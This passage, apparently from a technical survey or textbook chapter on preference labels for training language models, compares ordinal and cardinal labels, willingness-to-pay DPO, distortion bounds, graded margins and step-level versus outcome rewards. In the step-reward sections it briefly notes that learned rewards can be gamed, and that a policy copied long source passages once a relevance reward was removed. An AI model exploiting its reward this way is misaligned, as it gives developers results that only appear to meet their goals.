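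Response times might show where help is needed. Xing analyzed an existing experiment in which 25 people made 31,854 choices about which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters had set the angles, so they knew the true gap between the two bars' distances from the target. Participants' sensitivity to this gap differed by a factor of six. Average response time fell from 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close to 1.4 seconds at the largest gap. Response times therefore contained some information about the size of the gap, which the choice alone almost entirely lacked.

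A slow choice is harder to interpret when annotators compare language-model responses. An annotator might take a long time because two responses are equally good, or because one contains an error that is hard to find. An annotator who never suspects an error might choose quickly.

A more reliable check is to give experts a sample of the pairs with nearly even splits and plenty of time to judge them. If the experts are also split, the responses are probably close in value, or the experts want different things. If nearly all the experts choose the same response, the original annotators missed something. This check takes few labels. When the true gap is 4 and experts give the pair full attention, a majority of three experts picks the better response 99.9% of the time.

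## Labels that say which response is better but not by how much

Suppose someone compares two language models on three prompts. On a medical question, model A avoids a dangerous error that model B makes, and this person values the difference at 100. On the other two prompts, B's answers are slightly better written, and the person values each of those differences at 0.2. A is better by 99.6 overall, but B wins two of the three comparisons.

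Whitfill and Slocum (2025) use a similar example in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* to explain what most preference data lacks. *Ordinal* labels record only which response is better, while *cardinal* labels also record by how much. More careful annotators would help with the overlooked dose of painkiller, but not here, because the person in this example picked the better response every time.

Whitfill and Slocum prove that no training method can always find the best available model from ordinal labels. For example, suppose two models differ on only two prompts, a medical question and a request to polish a letter. The first model gives the better medical answer and the second writes the better letter. A hospital would prefer the first model and a publisher the second, but they agree on which medical answer and which letter are better, so their comparisons are identical. A method that receives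 only these comparisons returns the same model to both, so one of them gets the wrong model.

More comparisons don't help, because the hospital and the publisher prefer the same response in every pair. The problem also doesn't come from averaging over people who disagree, since each dataset reflects one customer's preferences.

The proof requires a trade-off. If a third available model gave the better medical answer and also wrote the better letter, the comparisons would be enough to identify it as the best. In practice, the KL penalty and the network's limited capacity force some trade-offs. Whitfill and Slocum followed 100 held-out comparisons through a DPO run. The average loss fell, but 27% of the comparisons ended with a higher loss than they started with.

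### Strength inferred from choice frequencies

The proof also assumes that people always choose the better response. In the Bradley-Terry model, they sometimes choose the worse one, but less often when the reward gap is larger. Suppose the hospital's reward gap is 3 for the medical answers and 1 for the letters. Its annotators then choose the better medical answer 95% of the time and the better letter 73% of the time. If the publisher's gaps are 1 and 3, these percentages are reversed. The two sets of labels differ, so a reward model can learn what each customer cares about. Wang, Liu and Jin (2023), among others, have proved that RLHF can find the best policy when the probability of choosing the better response depends on the reward gap in a known way.

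Whitfill and Slocum doubt that real choices do this. Nearly everyone prefers an answer without an obvious spelling mistake to the same answer with one, and sound medical advice to dangerous advice. Both choice frequencies are close to 100%, so the Bradley-Terry fit treats the two improvements as about equally important.

The frequencies might still differ slightly, but measuring such a difference takes a huge number of labels. With $n$ labels on a pair whose true gap is $\Delta$, the standard error of the estimated gap is about

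$$\frac{1}{\sqrt{n\,\sigma(\Delta)\,\big(1-\sigma(\Delta)\big)}}$$

Reducing this to 1 takes about 22 labels if the gap is 3, and about 22,000 if the gap is 10.

Whitfill and Slocum add that real datasets typically contain only one comparison of any two responses. A single win is compatible with a gap of 0.1 and with a gap of 10. If the reward model could give every response its own score, the fit would never converge, because raising the winner's score would always reduce the log-loss a little more. Other comparisons on the same prompt could limit this, but there are rarely any. Khorasani, Mikkola and Grossglauser (2026), in *Uncertainty-Normalized Margins for Direct Preference Optimization*, checked two public datasets of human preferences after removing ties. All but one of the 6,765 prompts in HelpSteer2 had a single pair of responses, as did 97% of the 22,756 prompts in HelpSteer3.

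Comparing each pair only once makes the strength of a preference harder to learn, but a real reward model can still learn something about it because it doesn't score each response independently. Suppose a dataset contains 1,000 different pairs in which one response has a spelling mistake and the other doesn't, and annotators choose the clean one in 950. The reward model can learn a penalty of about 3 for spelling mistakes. Kaufmann, Keim and colleagues (2025), in *ResponseRank*, explain that smooth networks pool similar pairs in this way. In their synthetic tests, Bradley-Terry models trained on single choices did learn something about the true distances between utilities, but Kaufmann and colleagues consider this information weak and unreliable.

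Pooling can't help once nearly everyone makes the same choice. In HelpSteer3, several annotators judged each pair and rated the strength of their preference from 1 to 3. Khorasani and colleagues took cases where all the annotators but one agreed on the better response, and checked whether the remaining annotator agreed too. When the others' average strength was 1.5 or less, 96% of the 3,236 held-out votes agreed with them. When it was higher, all 3,929 did, whether the strength was medium or high. These annotators reported a difference between medium and strong preferences that didn't show up in their choices at all. (The unanimity requirement makes agreement look higher than it is in the whole dataset.)

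Choice frequencies also don't separate how strongly people prefer a response from how hard the responses are to compare. In the painkiller example, a large but overlooked difference produced a nearly even split. Khorasani and colleagues, discussing prompts whose responses are harder to judge, likewise say that the frequencies determine only the ratio of the reward gap to the noise in people's judgments. Most methods assume that this noise is the same everywhere. According to *MixDPO* (2026), they typically use one fixed sensitivity to reward for all prompts, annotators and contexts.

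### Asking annotators for an amount of money

Whitfill and Slocum propose asking annotators how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. Economists have long used this amount, called *willingness to pay*, to measure how much people value goods. A rating from 1 to 5 wouldn't work because, unlike with dollars, a 5 isn't necessarily worth five times as much as a 1.

The change to DPO is small. If $w$ is the amount an annotator would pay to replace $y$ with $y'$, the new loss for that pair is

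$$\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y'\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y'\mid x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}-w\right)^2$$

Training makes the gap in implicit reward between the two responses match the amount. Whitfill and Slocum call this method cardinal DPO (CDPO). They prove that the corresponding version of RLHF finds the best available model if the amounts are accurate and cover every pair, and if money is worth the same to people however much they have already spent.

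Asking annotators how much they prefer a response could even solve the 60/40 example, in which 60% of people prefer A by 2 and 40% prefer B by 10. A squared loss fits the average, which correctly favors B by 2.8. But someone who exaggerates tenfold would get ten times the influence. Whitfill and Slocum limit this by dividing each annotator's amounts by their standard deviation, which puts everyone on the same scale but assumes that everyone cares equally about the quality of responses.

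Five annotators gave more than 25,000 of these judgments on pairs from Chatbot Arena and an Anthropic dataset. The amounts of money were hypothetical, and the annotators reported that stating one took only 6% to 10% longer than making a simple choice. On a small set that several annotators labeled, they agreed about 67% of the time, within the usual range for ordinary comparisons.

The amounts look sensible in the examples Whitfill and Slocum give. An annotator assigned a standardized value of 6.34 to replacing a spreadsheet error message with a real answer about data structures. A slightly more formal explanation of the nuclear family received 0.13. Whitfill and Slocum also argue that the amounts contradict Bradley-Terry because their distribution across all pairs isn't logistic. This is weak evidence, since the model makes an assumption about the noise in repeated judgments of one pair,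 which it takes to be logistic, but not about how the gap in value varies across pairs.

Their first experiment tested whether knowing how much better one response is than another helps to choose between models. The two models in each trial differed on only three prompts, so annotators could review every difference and decide which model they preferred overall. DPO and CDPO then chose between the models using labels for the individual prompts. In 401 trials, CDPO chose a model the annotator liked at least as much as the other 90.3% of the time, compared with 83.3% for DPO.

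The difference is statistically significant, but it comes from the 48 trials in which the two methods disagreed. CDPO's choice counted as right in 44 of these and DPO's in 16, with both counted as right if the annotator had no preference. Whitfill and Slocum also piloted several versions of the experiment and expanded one that looked promising, so some of the advantage may be luck. Still, this is their most direct evidence, because the annotators actually judged the models as a whole. It also shows that ordinal labels are usually enough to pick the right model when there are only three prompts to weigh.

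For the second experiment, Whitfill and Slocum fine-tuned a reward model on their willingness-to-pay data, used it in place of the annotators, and treated its scores as the true reward. They trained a seven-billion-parameter Mistral model on the simulated labels. CDPO received the exact reward gap for each pair, while DPO received only the sign of the gap. CDPO improved average reward by about 50% more than DPO did, and it did better after 2,000 training steps than DPO did after 14,000.

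This shows how much preference strength can matter under ideal conditions. The model that supplied the exact gaps also graded the results, and no person could state them so precisely. DPO's labels had no choice noise, so it could not infer strength from how often each response was chosen. Whitfill and Slocum conclude that CDPO would win even with a tenth as many labels, but the step counts suggest about a seventh, and only if the labels are perfect.

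The third experiment used the real amounts to train the same kind of model. The results, in percent, were:

| Measure | DPO | CDPO |
|---|---|---|
| Favors the preferred response | 51.1 | 51.6 |
| Same, weighted by willingness to pay | 52.8 | 56.7 |
| Same, weighted by importance as judged by Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 46.0 | 49.0 |
| Same, differences in substance only | 44.8 | 47.2 |
| Same, differences in style only | 66.7 | 55.6 |
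| Wins against GPT-4 on Arena-Hard | 3.8 | 5.9 |

CDPO got about as many pairs right as DPO, but did better on the important ones and worse on style, as intended. But most of these figures are close to chance, and they have no error bars. The style figures equal six ninths and five ninths, so they may come from very few pairs. On Arena-Hard, a test of difficult user requests, both models lost to GPT-4 more than nine times out of ten. A gain of 2.1 points on its 500 prompts is about ten extra wins.

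Changing the KL setting, $\beta$, made a larger difference than changing the type of label. The table uses $\beta=0.1$. With $\beta=0.01$, CDPO favored the preferred response 65% of the time and DPO 50%. With $\beta=0.25$, both did so 34% of the time. CDPO kept its advantage on the weighted measures at all three settings, which is stronger evidence that the advantage exists than of how large it is.

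### One strategy for many prompts

Zhao, Dai and Awasthi (2025), in *The Limits of Preference Data for Post-Training*, ask what perfect ordinal labels can achieve on tasks such as planning a trip, where no program can check the answer. In their account, a pretrained language model has a fixed set of response strategies, and further training only changes which one it uses for each prompt. They cite findings that reasoning behavior is already present in pretrained models, and that reinforcement learning on a single example can work well.

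The language model maps each prompt to an internal representation, then picks a strategy based on that representation. There are far more possible prompts than representations, so the model must treat many different prompts alike. For example, it may not be able to predict which math problems it will get wrong.

Suppose a language model can't tell three prompts apart, so it has to use the same strategy on all of them. The table shows what each strategy is worth. The last column shows each strategy's Borda count, which gives it two points for each prompt where it ranks first, one where it ranks second and none where it ranks last.

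| Strategy | Prompt 1 | Prompt 2 | Prompt 3 | Total value | Borda points |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 |
| B | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| C | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 2.7 | 3 |

RLHF without a KL penalty picks A, although C is worth 0.7 more. Nash learning also picks A, because A beats each of the others on two of the three prompts.

No other method can reliably fix this, because every comparison would come out the same if C were worth only 0.1 on each prompt. C's total would then be 0.3, and A would be the right choice. The labels show that C comes second every time, but not whether it is nearly as good as the best strategy or nearly as bad as the worst. The Borda count fails to select a good compromise here, whereas it favored a mediocre one in the earlier example with short, medium and long summaries.

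If the language model could tell the prompts apart, it would use A on the first two and B on the third, for a total of 3, and comparisons would be enough to learn this. As in Whitfill and Slocum's proof, the strength of a preference matters because the policy can't give the better response to every prompt.

### How much perfect comparisons can lose

Zhao and colleagues prove that this problem can arise for any pretrained model and any training method, even with unlimited, noise-free labels. When there are far more prompts than strategies or representations, the best available policy can be better than the trained one by a factor of order $\sqrt{m}$, where $m$ is the number of strategies. This factor is the distortion when prompts, rather than annotators, are treated as the voters, so it can arise even if all annotators agree.

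A simplified version of their construction shows where the square root comes from. Suppose there are 100 strategies and ten equally large groups of prompts that the language model can't tell apart. A different strategy comes first in each group, and the rest follow in a fixed order. Whatever the training method does with these rankings, the trained policy must use some first-place strategy $s$ no more than 10% of the time.

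The rankings are compatible with $s$ being worth 1 in its own group, where everything else is worth almost nothing, while all strategies are worth about 0.01 in the other nine groups. The average value of the trained policy is then at most

$$0.1\times0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.019$$

Always using $s$ would be worth $0.1\times1+0.9\times0.01=0.109$, or 5.7 times as much. With 10,000 strategies and 100 groups, the same calculation gives a factor of about 51.

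The theorem describes a worst case, in which the utilities are chosen to make the trained policy look bad and most prompts hardly matter. Nobody knows how many strategies a real language model has, or how well choosing among fixed strategies describes its training. So the theorem rules out a general guarantee, but it doesn't predict how much a typical project loses.

Here too, noise in annotators' choices can show how much better one response is than another. If annotators follow the Bradley-Terry model with the values in the three-prompt table, they choose A over C 52.5% of the time on each of the first two prompts, but only 28.9% of the time on the third. A reward model that can distinguish the prompts would learn that C is 0.1 worse than A on each of the first two and 0.9 better on the third. RLHF would then pick C, even though the policy still can't distinguish the prompts.

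Zhao and colleagues respond that this depends on the exact form of the noise. Suppose people instead choose the first of two responses with probability $u_1/(u_1+u_2)$, where $u_1$ and $u_2$ are the values of the responses. Values of 0.9 and 0.1 on one prompt then give the same 90% majority as 0.009 and 0.001 on another. We can learn from the comparisons how many times better one response is than another, but we can't tell whether the prompt matters. Under this rule, the possible loss is of order $m$, ignoring logarithmic factors.

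These choices also fit a Bradley-Terry model perfectly, with $r=\log u$ as the reward. As before, adding a constant to the rewards of all responses to a prompt doesn't change the predicted choices. This was harmless when $r$ was the utility, but if the utility is $e^r$, it multiplies the value of every response to that prompt and so affects which prompts the policy should put first. The developer couldn't tell from a perfect fit on held-out choices whether the utility is $r$ or $e^r$.

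### Backtracking in mathematical reasoning

Zhao and colleagues apply their argument to *backtracking*, in which a language model interrupts a solution to recheck an earlier step. In responses from the reasoning model DeepSeek R1 to ten problems, they found that the vast majority of backtracking served no purpose. But a language model can't reliably detect its own mistakes, so frequent checking may be a good general strategy. It makes most solutions a little longer and prevents a few wrong answers, much as C does slightly worse on two prompts but much better on the third.

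To test whether preference labels would reward backtracking, they had Gemini 2.0 Flash generate ten answers to each of 100 questions, 50 from MATH and 50 from LiveBench. They kept the questions it had answered correctly both with and without backtracking. Gemini 2.0 Pro then acted as the annotator, with either detailed instructions modeled on InstructGPT's or a short request to pick the better answer. It compared the shortest direct answer with the longest backtracking one and, in a second test, with the shortest backtracking one.

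| Dataset | Instructions | Prefers direct answer to longest backtracking one | Prefers direct answer to shortest backtracking one |
|---|---|---|---|
| LiveBench | Detailed | 52% | 56% |
| LiveBench | Short | 70% | 70% |
| MATH | Detailed | 78% | 72% |
| MATH | Short | 94% | 78% |

The annotator model usually preferred the direct answer, even when the backtracking answer was as short as possible. With at most 50 questions per dataset, 52% and 56% are too close to an even split to be strong evidence of a preference, but the MATH results are clear. Human annotators might choose differently.

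Preferring the direct answer is reasonable when both answers are correct. The experiment leaves out cases where backtracking catches an error, and in those cases an annotator who notices the error would choose the answer that backtracks. Whether training on all the comparisons would discourage backtracking depends on how the reward model weighs correctness against tidiness.

For example, suppose answers are correct 90% of the time with backtracking and 70% of the time without it, and the policy can't tell which problems need it. The reward model scores a correct answer $G$ points above a wrong one. It also deducts 1.27 points for backtracking, which is the gap that corresponds to the 78% preference in the MATH test. Backtracking then earns the higher average score only if

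$$0.9\,G-1.27>0.7\,G,\qquad\text{that is, if}\qquad G>6.3$$

The fitted $G$ is this high only if annotators choose correct answers over wrong ones more than 99.8% of the time. If they choose correctly 95% of the time, $G$ is 2.9 and training favors direct answers, which are wrong three times as often.

Asking annotators to make fewer mistakes would raise $G$, but its right value depends on how much a correct solution is worth compared with a tidy one. In mathematics, developers can avoid the problem by rewarding correct answers directly. For open-ended research or trip planning, they could tell annotators not to penalize backtracking, but as Zhao and colleagues point out, this works only if developers already know which strategies are good.

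### Ties and a few ratings

Zhao and colleagues suggest letting annotators call a tie unless one response is much better. In the three-prompt example, C would then tie with A on the first two prompts and with B on the third. If a tie counts as half a win, the Borda points become 3 for A, 1.5 for B and 4.5 for C, so RLHF picks C.

The result depends on how large a gap annotators will call a tie. Suppose C is worth 0.6 on each prompt and annotators treat gaps of up to 0.4 as ties. They would give the same labels as before, and RLHF would again pick C, although its total of 1.8 is now lower than A's 2. Zhao and colleagues expect ties to work mainly for tasks where responses either succeed or fail.

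They consider adding a few cardinal labels more promising, and cite a theorem about elections by Amanatidis and colleagues (2021). Comparisons already give the ranking of strategies on each prompt. An annotator can rate the top strategy, then use binary search to find where in the ranking the value drops to a half, a quarter and so on of the top strategy's value. This takes on the order of $(\log m)^2$ ratings per prompt, which, ignoring constants, is about 44 for 100 strategies and 177 for 10,000. The distortion stays below a constant, however many strategies there are.

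In the three-prompt example, it would be enough to rate C once per prompt on a scale from the worst strategy (0) to the best (1). But the theorem requires accurate ratings that mean the same thing on every prompt, and it covers elections with a single winner. Zhao and colleagues leave open how to collect such ratings in practice.

### Graded preferences and margins

Many datasets already contain some information about how strong a preference is. HelpSteer2 and HelpSteer3 use seven levels, from much worse to much better. Such grades can provide more information about the reward that choices alone would eventually reveal, as well as information that choices would never reveal.

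*Reward Modeling with Ordinal Feedback* (2024) treats a grade such as "slightly better" as an estimate of the chance that people in the population prefer one response to the other. It proves that grades have a statistical advantage over binary labels if the grades are right on average, and the result also holds for DPO. If 70% of people prefer A, a single choice contributes a 1 or a 0, but a grade of "slightly better" can contribute something close to 0.7, which makes the feedback less sparse. But a grade that only measures how often people choose a response will be about the same for a spelling mistake and for dangerous medical advice if nearly everyone chooses the same way in both cases.

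Developers have used grades in several improvised ways. Meta's Llama 2 project subtracted a *margin* from the reward gap in the Bradley-Terry loss:

$$-\log\sigma\big(r(x,y_w)-r(x,y_l)-m\big)$$

With $m=3$ for "significantly better" and $m=0$ for "negligibly better", the loss pushes the reward of a strongly preferred response further above that of the rejected one. HelpSteer2's developers instead multiplied the loss by a number that depended on the grade. Afsharrad, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Binary Preferences*, object that both methods use hand-picked numbers that don't follow from any account of how people assign grades.

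They propose to learn a threshold $\zeta_k$ for each grade along with the reward:

$$P(\text{grade}\ge k)=\sigma(\Delta-\zeta_k)$$

where $\Delta$ is the reward gap. If the threshold for "much better" is 6, annotators use that grade 5% of the time when the gap is 3, and 98% of the time when the gap is 10. Simple choices barely differ between these two cases, at 95% and 99.995%. With a known threshold, estimating the gap of 10 to within a standard error of 1 takes about 57 grades instead of 22,000 choices.

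Afsharrad and colleagues tested several versions of their method on three language models, two training datasets and two benchmarks. Their main version had the highest average score in 7 of the 12 combinations, and one of the improvised methods beat it in the other five. In a separate test against plain Bradley-Terry, it ranked 282 pairs wrongly, compared with 433 for Bradley-Terry, and its average reward gap on the pairs it got wrong was 87% smaller. Part of that smaller gap may be an effect of scale, because their method penalizes large thresholds, which also keeps the rewards small.

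Khorasani and colleagues found that margins alone improved DPO only slightly. They trained an eight-billion-parameter Llama model on HelpSteer3 and used an existing reward model to score its responses to 800 prompts. The version trained with fixed margins beat the DPO version 54.8% of the time, a small but statistically significant lead, though its average score wasn't significantly higher. Dividing each response's log-ratio by its length and estimating a noise level for each prompt raised the win rate to 65.3%. They caution that the estimated noise level may reflect training errors as well as how hard the prompt is to judge.

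Kaufmann and colleagues use only the order of preference strengths. Their method sorts a group of comparisons from strongest to weakest preference and trains the reward gaps to follow that order. They tried it on MultiPref, a dataset with four annotations per pair. Measuring strength by agreement between annotators raised accuracy on RewardBench 2 by 3.0 points over Bradley-Terry. Using the annotators' own descriptions of a preference as slight or clear added only 0.6 points, which wasn't statistically significant, and response times didn't help. Agreement is a choice frequency, so the most useful signal in this test was one that Bradley-Terry fits already use when there are several labels per pair.

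Annotators may find it easier to compare two improvements than to put a number on either. The hospital and the publisher would disagree about whether the better medical answer or the better letter matters more, so asking them would let a developer distinguish their preferences without amounts of money. Kaufmann and colleagues cite a 1955 result that, under reasonable assumptions, comparisons of differences determine a utility function except for its zero point and unit. Their experiments inferred the order of the differences from other signals instead of asking annotators to compare them.

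## One label for a whole response

Even a label that records how much better one response is doesn't show which part of it made the difference. Suppose a language model answers a question about Canberra in three sentences. The first correctly calls it the capital of Australia, the second wrongly dates its founding to 1813 instead of 1913, and the third gives roughly the right population. Annotators prefer an accurate answer to this one 95% of the time, so the reward model learns to score the flawed answer 3 points lower. The labels fit any division of those 3 points among the sentences:

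| Division | Capital | Founding date | Population | Total | Total with the date corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right | 0 | −3 | 0 | −3 | 0 |
| Even | −1 | −1 | −1 | −3 | −2 |
| Wrong | −3 | 0 | 0 | −3 | −3 |

All three divisions give this answer the correct score, but only the first gives the correct score once the date is corrected. More labels on the same pair wouldn't help to choose between the divisions, but comparisons of answers that combine the sentences differently would help. A large dataset may contain many such comparisons.

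### How a single reward slows training

Late rewards also make it harder to train the policy, even if the reward model is perfect. Most training algorithms follow the *policy gradient*, the direction in which small changes to the policy raise the average reward fastest:

$$\nabla J=\mathbb{E}\Big[R(x,y)\sum_t\nabla\log\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})\Big]$$

Here $R$ is the reward for the complete response and $y_t$ is its $t$-th token. Every token gets the same multiplier, so a low reward for the Canberra answer makes both the wrong date and the correct sentence about the capital less likely. The mistaken penalty on the correct sentence averages out over many responses, because that sentence also appears in good answers.

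Suppose a policy writes ten sentences, each true half the time and independently of the others. The reward is the number of true sentences, and training can adjust the log-odds that each one is true. For any one sentence, the gradient estimate from a single response averages ¼. The other nine sentences add noise with a standard deviation of ¾, even after the algorithm subtracts the average reward to reduce it. Estimating the gradient to within about 10% takes 900 responses, or 9,900 if the policy writes 100 sentences. If each sentence had its own reward, again with the average subtracted, every response would give an estimate of exactly ¼, so one response would be enough.

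Chaudhari and colleagues describe the usual remedy, which is to train a second network, called a critic or *value model*, to predict the final reward from a partial response. The change in this prediction after each sentence serves as that sentence's reward. In the example, a perfect value model would remove all the noise. But the value model has to learn from the same late rewards, so its early predictions may be poor.

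### Experiments with labels on sentences and steps

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023) tested the effect of reward timing in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*. They trained GPT-2 to continue web text without toxic language, using an existing toxicity classifier as the reward. One version received a single reward at the end of the text, while the other received a reward after each sentence, equal to the drop in the toxicity score since the previous sentence. The sentence rewards add up to the single reward, apart from a constant, so the versions differed only in when the reward arrived.

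The toxicity score fell from 0.192 to 0.130 with the single reward and to 0.081 with sentence rewards, which also kept the text more fluent. The texts were at most 48 tokens long, so the timing of rewards can matter even for short responses. The experiment doesn't show whether more training with the single reward would have closed the gap.

For their second experiment, Wu and colleagues collected human labels on long answers to factual questions. Annotators either compared four answers in pairs or marked irrelevant phrases, false sentences and missing information in one answer. Each task took about six minutes per question. The researchers trained one reward model on the comparisons and three on the marked errors, one for each type of error. The model trained on comparisons predicted only 57.2% of choices correctly.

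On 200 test questions, annotators preferred the policy trained on marked errors 61 times and the other policy 49 times, with ties on the rest. Chance could easily produce that difference. The lead in completeness was clearer, at 39 wins to 19, but part of that lead may come from scoring each type of error separately rather than from marking where errors occur.

Separate scores also require the developer to decide how much weight to give each type of error, and the developer can choose the wrong weights even when the labels locate every error. When Wu and colleagues removed the relevance reward, the average answer grew from 102 to 179 tokens because the policy copied long passages from its sources.

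The first large comparison in mathematics found similar error rates in final answers whether a model was trained on answer correctness alone or on complete solutions. In *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback*, Uesato, Kushman and colleagues (2022) trained a 70-billion-parameter model on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems. A version trained only on whether its final answers were correct got 23.5% of the test problems wrong. A version trained to imitate complete human solutions got 22.3% wrong, but it used hundreds of tokens of supervision per problem, compared with one to four for the first version.

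They also used reward models to choose among 96 solutions to each problem. With the same policy, the chosen solutions were wrong on 14.8% of problems when the reward model was trained on final answers, and on 14.1% when it was trained on human labels for each step.

The reasoning differed more. With the best method that trained directly on final answers, 12.4% of solutions with the right final answer contained a wrong step, compared with 3.8% after training on step labels. These figures are rough because annotators often disagreed. Counting only errors that both annotators found gives 2.1% and 0.5%, and counting errors that either found gives 22.8% and 7.1%.

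Uesato and colleagues also found that a reward model trained only on final answers had learned to judge individual steps fairly well. Its judgments of partial solutions agreed with human step labels 85% of the time, but with its own training labels only 77%. They suspect that recognizing a correct step is easier than working out the final answer, and caution that the result may be specific to mathematics, where wrong steps rarely lead to right answers.

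Six months later, Lightman, Kosaraju and colleagues at OpenAI (2023), in *Let's Verify Step by Step*, found a clear advantage for step labels. They used harder problems, from the MATH dataset, and collected about 800,000 step labels on 75,000 solutions. When their reward model chose among many solutions written by a version of GPT-4, its choice was correct on 78.2% of 500 test problems. On 234 questions from recent exams, its choice was correct 72.9% of the time, compared with 63.8% for a reward model trained on final answers and 61.3% for taking the most common answer.

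The two reward models had learned from different solutions, so Lightman and colleagues ran a controlled test with smaller models. They used the large reward model in place of human labelers to give the same solutions either step labels or outcome labels. Training on step labels gave better results at every dataset size.

Their explanation is that on hard problems, most solutions contain a mistake, so learning that one more solution is wrong gives little information. If 90% of ten-step solutions are wrong, an outcome label gives about 0.5 bits. If the first mistake is equally likely at each step, locating it adds about 3 bits. When there is no answer key, marking the first mistake may take little extra work, because a person checking a solution has to look for it anyway.

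The two studies are compatible. Lightman and colleagues point out that in their data a small number of step labels did about as well as a large number of outcome labels, and that step labels did better when the numbers were equal. They didn't train the policy on their reward models, so their results concern how many labels are needed, not how long training takes.

### Step-level rewards in 2025 and 2026

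Step labels still come mostly from people or from sampled continuations, according to *LeanPRM* (2026). In the second method, which *MM-PRM* (2025) explains, a language model finishes a partial solution several times, and the share of correct final answers becomes the label for the last step of the partial solution. With ten continuations, this share has a standard error of up to 16 percentage points. The method also requires answers that a program can check. *LeanPRM* instead takes its labels from Lean, a program that verifies formal proofs, and uses them to train a model that judges proofs written in ordinary language.

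Step rewards can still help a lot with small models. *Reward Granularity in RLVR* (2026) reports that training on step rewards alone raised accuracy on GSM8K from 33.1% to 63.7%, while training on final answers alone raised it to 53.8%. Weighting the two equally raised it to 57.4%.

Step-level reward models have a weaker record on harder problems. *Step-Wise Formal Verification for LLM-Based Mathematical Problem Solving* (2025) cites findings that they generalized poorly beyond GSM8K and MATH, and did worse than language models prompted to criticize each step. Scoring each step also takes more computation than scoring the whole response once. *Reward Models Are Secretly Value Functions* (2026) cites examples of rewards for single tokens and for short segments of text. But one score for the complete response is still a standard design, as *Performance Foundations of Parallel & Distributed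 Reasoning Language Models* (2026) describes.

Another objection is that a learned step reward gives the policy more to exploit. *Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) argues that step-level reward models bring back the reward-model errors that automatic checks of final answers had removed. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) describes step rewards as denser but easier to game.

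### Denser rewards from the same labels

Developers can also spread a single reward over the response without collecting new labels. One way is to choose a function $\Phi$ that scores partial responses and equals the final reward on complete ones. Each token's reward is then the change in $\Phi$:

$$r_t=\Phi(x,y_{\le t})-\Phi(x,y_{<t}),\qquad \sum_t r_t=R(x,y)-\Phi(x,\varnothing)$$

The total differs from the original reward only by a constant for each prompt, so the best policy stays the same even if $\Phi$ divides the reward badly. This is called *potential-based shaping*, and *Agentic In-Context Learning* (2026) recommends it for adding intermediate rewards without changing which actions are best. Wu and colleagues' toxicity rewards have this form. Shaping can speed up training, but it can't correct a reward model that gives the complete response the wrong score.

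DPO's implicit reward also divides among tokens, because the log-probability of a response is the sum of the log-probabilities of its tokens:

$$\beta\log\frac{\pi(y\mid x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x)}=\sum_t\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_t\mid x,y_{<t})}$$

*Learning Process Rewards via Success Visitation Matching for Efficient RL* (2026) describes methods that train a reward model on outcomes and use its log-probabilities as dense rewards.

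Other methods reward each step using the estimated probability of eventually succeeding. Jia, Rakhlin and Xie (2025), in *Do We Need to Verify Step by Step?*, prove that rewarding each step by how much better it is than the policy's average step leads to the best policy. Using the probability itself as the reward can teach the policy to add unnecessary steps. For example, a solution with ten steps at a 90% chance of success gets a total reward of 9, while a direct solution with three steps at 100% gets only 3. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* defines the reward for a solution as a sum of such probabilities, optionally discounted, which has this problem.

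Adding up step scores is one assumption about how steps combine. *The Weakest Link Tells It All* (2026) instead assumes that a chain of reasoning is only as good as its worst step, and uses this assumption to learn step scores from final-answer labels. This suits a proof, which one invalid step can ruin, but it suits the Canberra answer less well because the correct sentences are still useful.

A reward model can also reason in text before giving its verdict. *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a language model to check a solution, label every step and then judge the final answer. The training reward depends only on whether that final judgment is correct, but checking the steps carefully helps the model judge correctly. Trained on 3,200 labeled solutions, a four-billion-parameter model scored 85.2 out of 100 on ProcessBench, a test of finding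 mistakes in mathematical solutions. It beat every other trained step-level reward model in the comparison, as well as GPT-5.4-Instruct and Claude-4.7-Opus used as judges.

This is strong evidence that outcome labels can teach a model to locate errors. But the method relies on the language model's existing knowledge of mathematics, and the reward doesn't prevent the model from reaching the right verdict with wrong step labels. The method would also be harder to apply to matters of taste, where a model can't work out from the text alone which sentence annotators disliked.

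### Reasoning models trained on one reward per answer

Reasoning models are the strongest practical evidence against the need for step labels. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* reports that DeepSeek trained its R1 model on outcome rewards only, although R1's solutions can be very long. So a late reward doesn't prevent a language model from learning long chains of reasoning. OpenAI may have used step-level reward models for its own reasoning models, but it hasn't published its method.

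However, R1's rewards were unusually good. A program can check millions of mathematical answers at low cost and almost without error, so developers can collect the extra samples that late rewards require. Human comparisons are expensive and noisy. R1 shows that training can overcome the delay, but it doesn't show that a reward model can learn what matters in a long essay from a few thousand comparisons.

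There is also a theoretical argument that the delay is harmless, because we can treat the complete response as a single action with a single, immediate reward. The formula for the best policy under a KL penalty contains only this reward, and DPO's loss requires nothing more. Credit assignment is still a problem in practice because there are far too many possible responses to try each one, so training has to generalize from one response to others that share some of its parts.

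Jia and colleagues show that learning from outcome labels needs at most polynomially more data than learning from step labels as responses get longer, whereas earlier analyses suggested an exponential increase. They assume that the reward is a sum over steps, that the reward class contains the true reward, and that the data cover every combination of situation and action that the trained policy will encounter. The result extends to Bradley-Terry comparisons, but the bound then includes a factor of $e^{2V}$, where $V$ is the range of possible rewards, and this factor is about 22,000 when $V = 5$.

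The coverage condition is hard to meet for text. In a maze, many paths lead through the same square, so the data can cover every square without covering every path. When a language model writes, each situation includes everything written so far, so covering the situations essentially means covering complete responses, as Jia and colleagues acknowledge. If a trained policy is twice as likely as the starting model to write each of ten sentences, it is 1,024 times as likely to write all ten. The theorem still holds, but its guarantee becomes very weak for both outcome labels and step labels. A real network can do better by recognizing similar sentences in different responses, which the theorem doesn't account for.

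### What late feedback costs

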